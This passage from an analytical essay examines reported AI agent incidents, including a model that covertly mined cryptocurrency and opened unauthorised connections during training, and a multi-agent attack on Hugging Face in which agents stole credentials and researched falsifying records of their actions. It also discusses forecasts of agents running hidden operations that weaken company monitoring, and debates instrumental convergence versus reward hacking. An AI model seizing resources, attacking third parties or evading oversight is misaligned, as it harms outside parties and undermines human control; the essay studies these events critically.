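In an earlier case, it is much less clear why the agent took resources. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model built to carry out programming tasks using software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the traffic returned in several runs, and its timing matched episodes when the agent was using tools and running code.

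The team found from its logs that the agent itself had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors set aside for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it to.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests that the actions served a goal, but the paper doesn't identify one. An agent might mine cryptocurrency to pay for more computing power, but if ROME had no way to spend the proceeds, the mining wouldn't have helped with its task. The mining also took computing power away from training. The paper doesn't report how much computing power the agent diverted or how long the mining lasted.

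The agent may have started mining without an instrumental goal. It might have reproduced mining scripts from its training data, or tried unusual actions while it was learning. Taylor's suggestion that training can produce power-seeking that isn't a means to anything would also fit. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what the agent wrote before it began mining, whether it tried to use the money, and whether episodes with mining earned more reward. ROME is good evidence that an agent can take valuable resources without being told to, but weak evidence that it took them because they were useful for its goal.

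### A warning shot or a failed prediction

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that she sees the Hugging Face attack as a major warning, more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved a single agent editing its tests or finding an answer file, whereas in the attack over a thousand agents worked together for days, and some researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

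Cotra worries that a similar jump could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more and more of its work to AI. In late August 2026, she thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. This forecast depends heavily on what agents will be able to do and what they will have reasons to do. Cotra acknowledges that the agents in the attack weren't trying very hard to hide from people or pursue a long-term plan.

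Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws the related lesson that rogue groups of agents may tend to have ambitious goals. A group can attempt projects that would be hopeless for one agent, so its members may have reasons to seek access that none of them could use alone. In this case, however, the agents were still trying to pass a test.

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used "instrumental convergence", the theory behind such warnings, so vaguely that it may not have made any meaningful predictions about the world. On the best interpretation Arepo can find, its predictions are much worse than we should want from a general model of AI behaviour. Arepo also criticises how people have applied the concept to the Hugging Face attack, and recommends replacing it with a framework better grounded in evidence.

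Arepo is right that we shouldn't count every theft of credentials as a success for the theory. Bostrom's list doesn't predict when agents will attack a third party, how many will join in, or which of them will give up their runs, nor does it predict that they will help strangers. OpenAI describes the incident as reward hacking, meaning that agents found unintended ways to earn a reward. That explains much of what happened without any claim about what most possible goals would lead agents to do.

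A more precise version of the theory is that an agent has an instrumental reason to seek outside access if it wants a passing score, believes the scorer stands in its way, and sees how the access might help. This could prove false of real agents, for example if they were just as likely to seek access they knew would be useless. The explanation is also compatible with reward hacking, which describes what the agents were trying to get, while instrumental reasoning could explain why they wanted a stranger's credentials to get it. The incident fits this limited claim but can't confirm it without a comparison group.

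The agents' own language can make the attack seem more purposeful than it was. They wrote about a "swarm" and a "collective", but they also ignored each other's instructions and overwrote each other's work. The essay *walter mitty effects in ai incident* warns that both the agents and the people interpreting them may have believed more of a story than the evidence supported. An agent can also act competently on a badly mistaken story, as these agents did when they planned around a scorer that didn't exist.

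### Broad models in both cases

Every agent in these incidents ran on a broad language model, so the incidents, like the laboratory tests, can't show whether breadth is necessary. They do give some evidence that it isn't enough. Only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched joined the message board, although many others may never have found it. Some that found it refused to take part in the attack because they considered it unethical.

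A later OpenAI test measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of hacking task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These may have changed the goal the model pursued, the actions it treated as acceptable, or the actions available to it, but they could hardly have made it a hundred times less general.

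Breadth helped the agents in OpenAI's test find opportunities. They read a research paper, searched the internet, and persuaded others to run experiments. A program whose world model covered only the software it had to hack couldn't have chosen to attack Hugging Face, however much time it had.

Broad knowledge also gave the agents a mistaken reason to attack. They thought they faced the stricter scorer because they had read about the test and applied what they read to their own situation. An agent that had the correct flag but knew nothing about the paper might have submitted the flag and passed without attacking Hugging Face.
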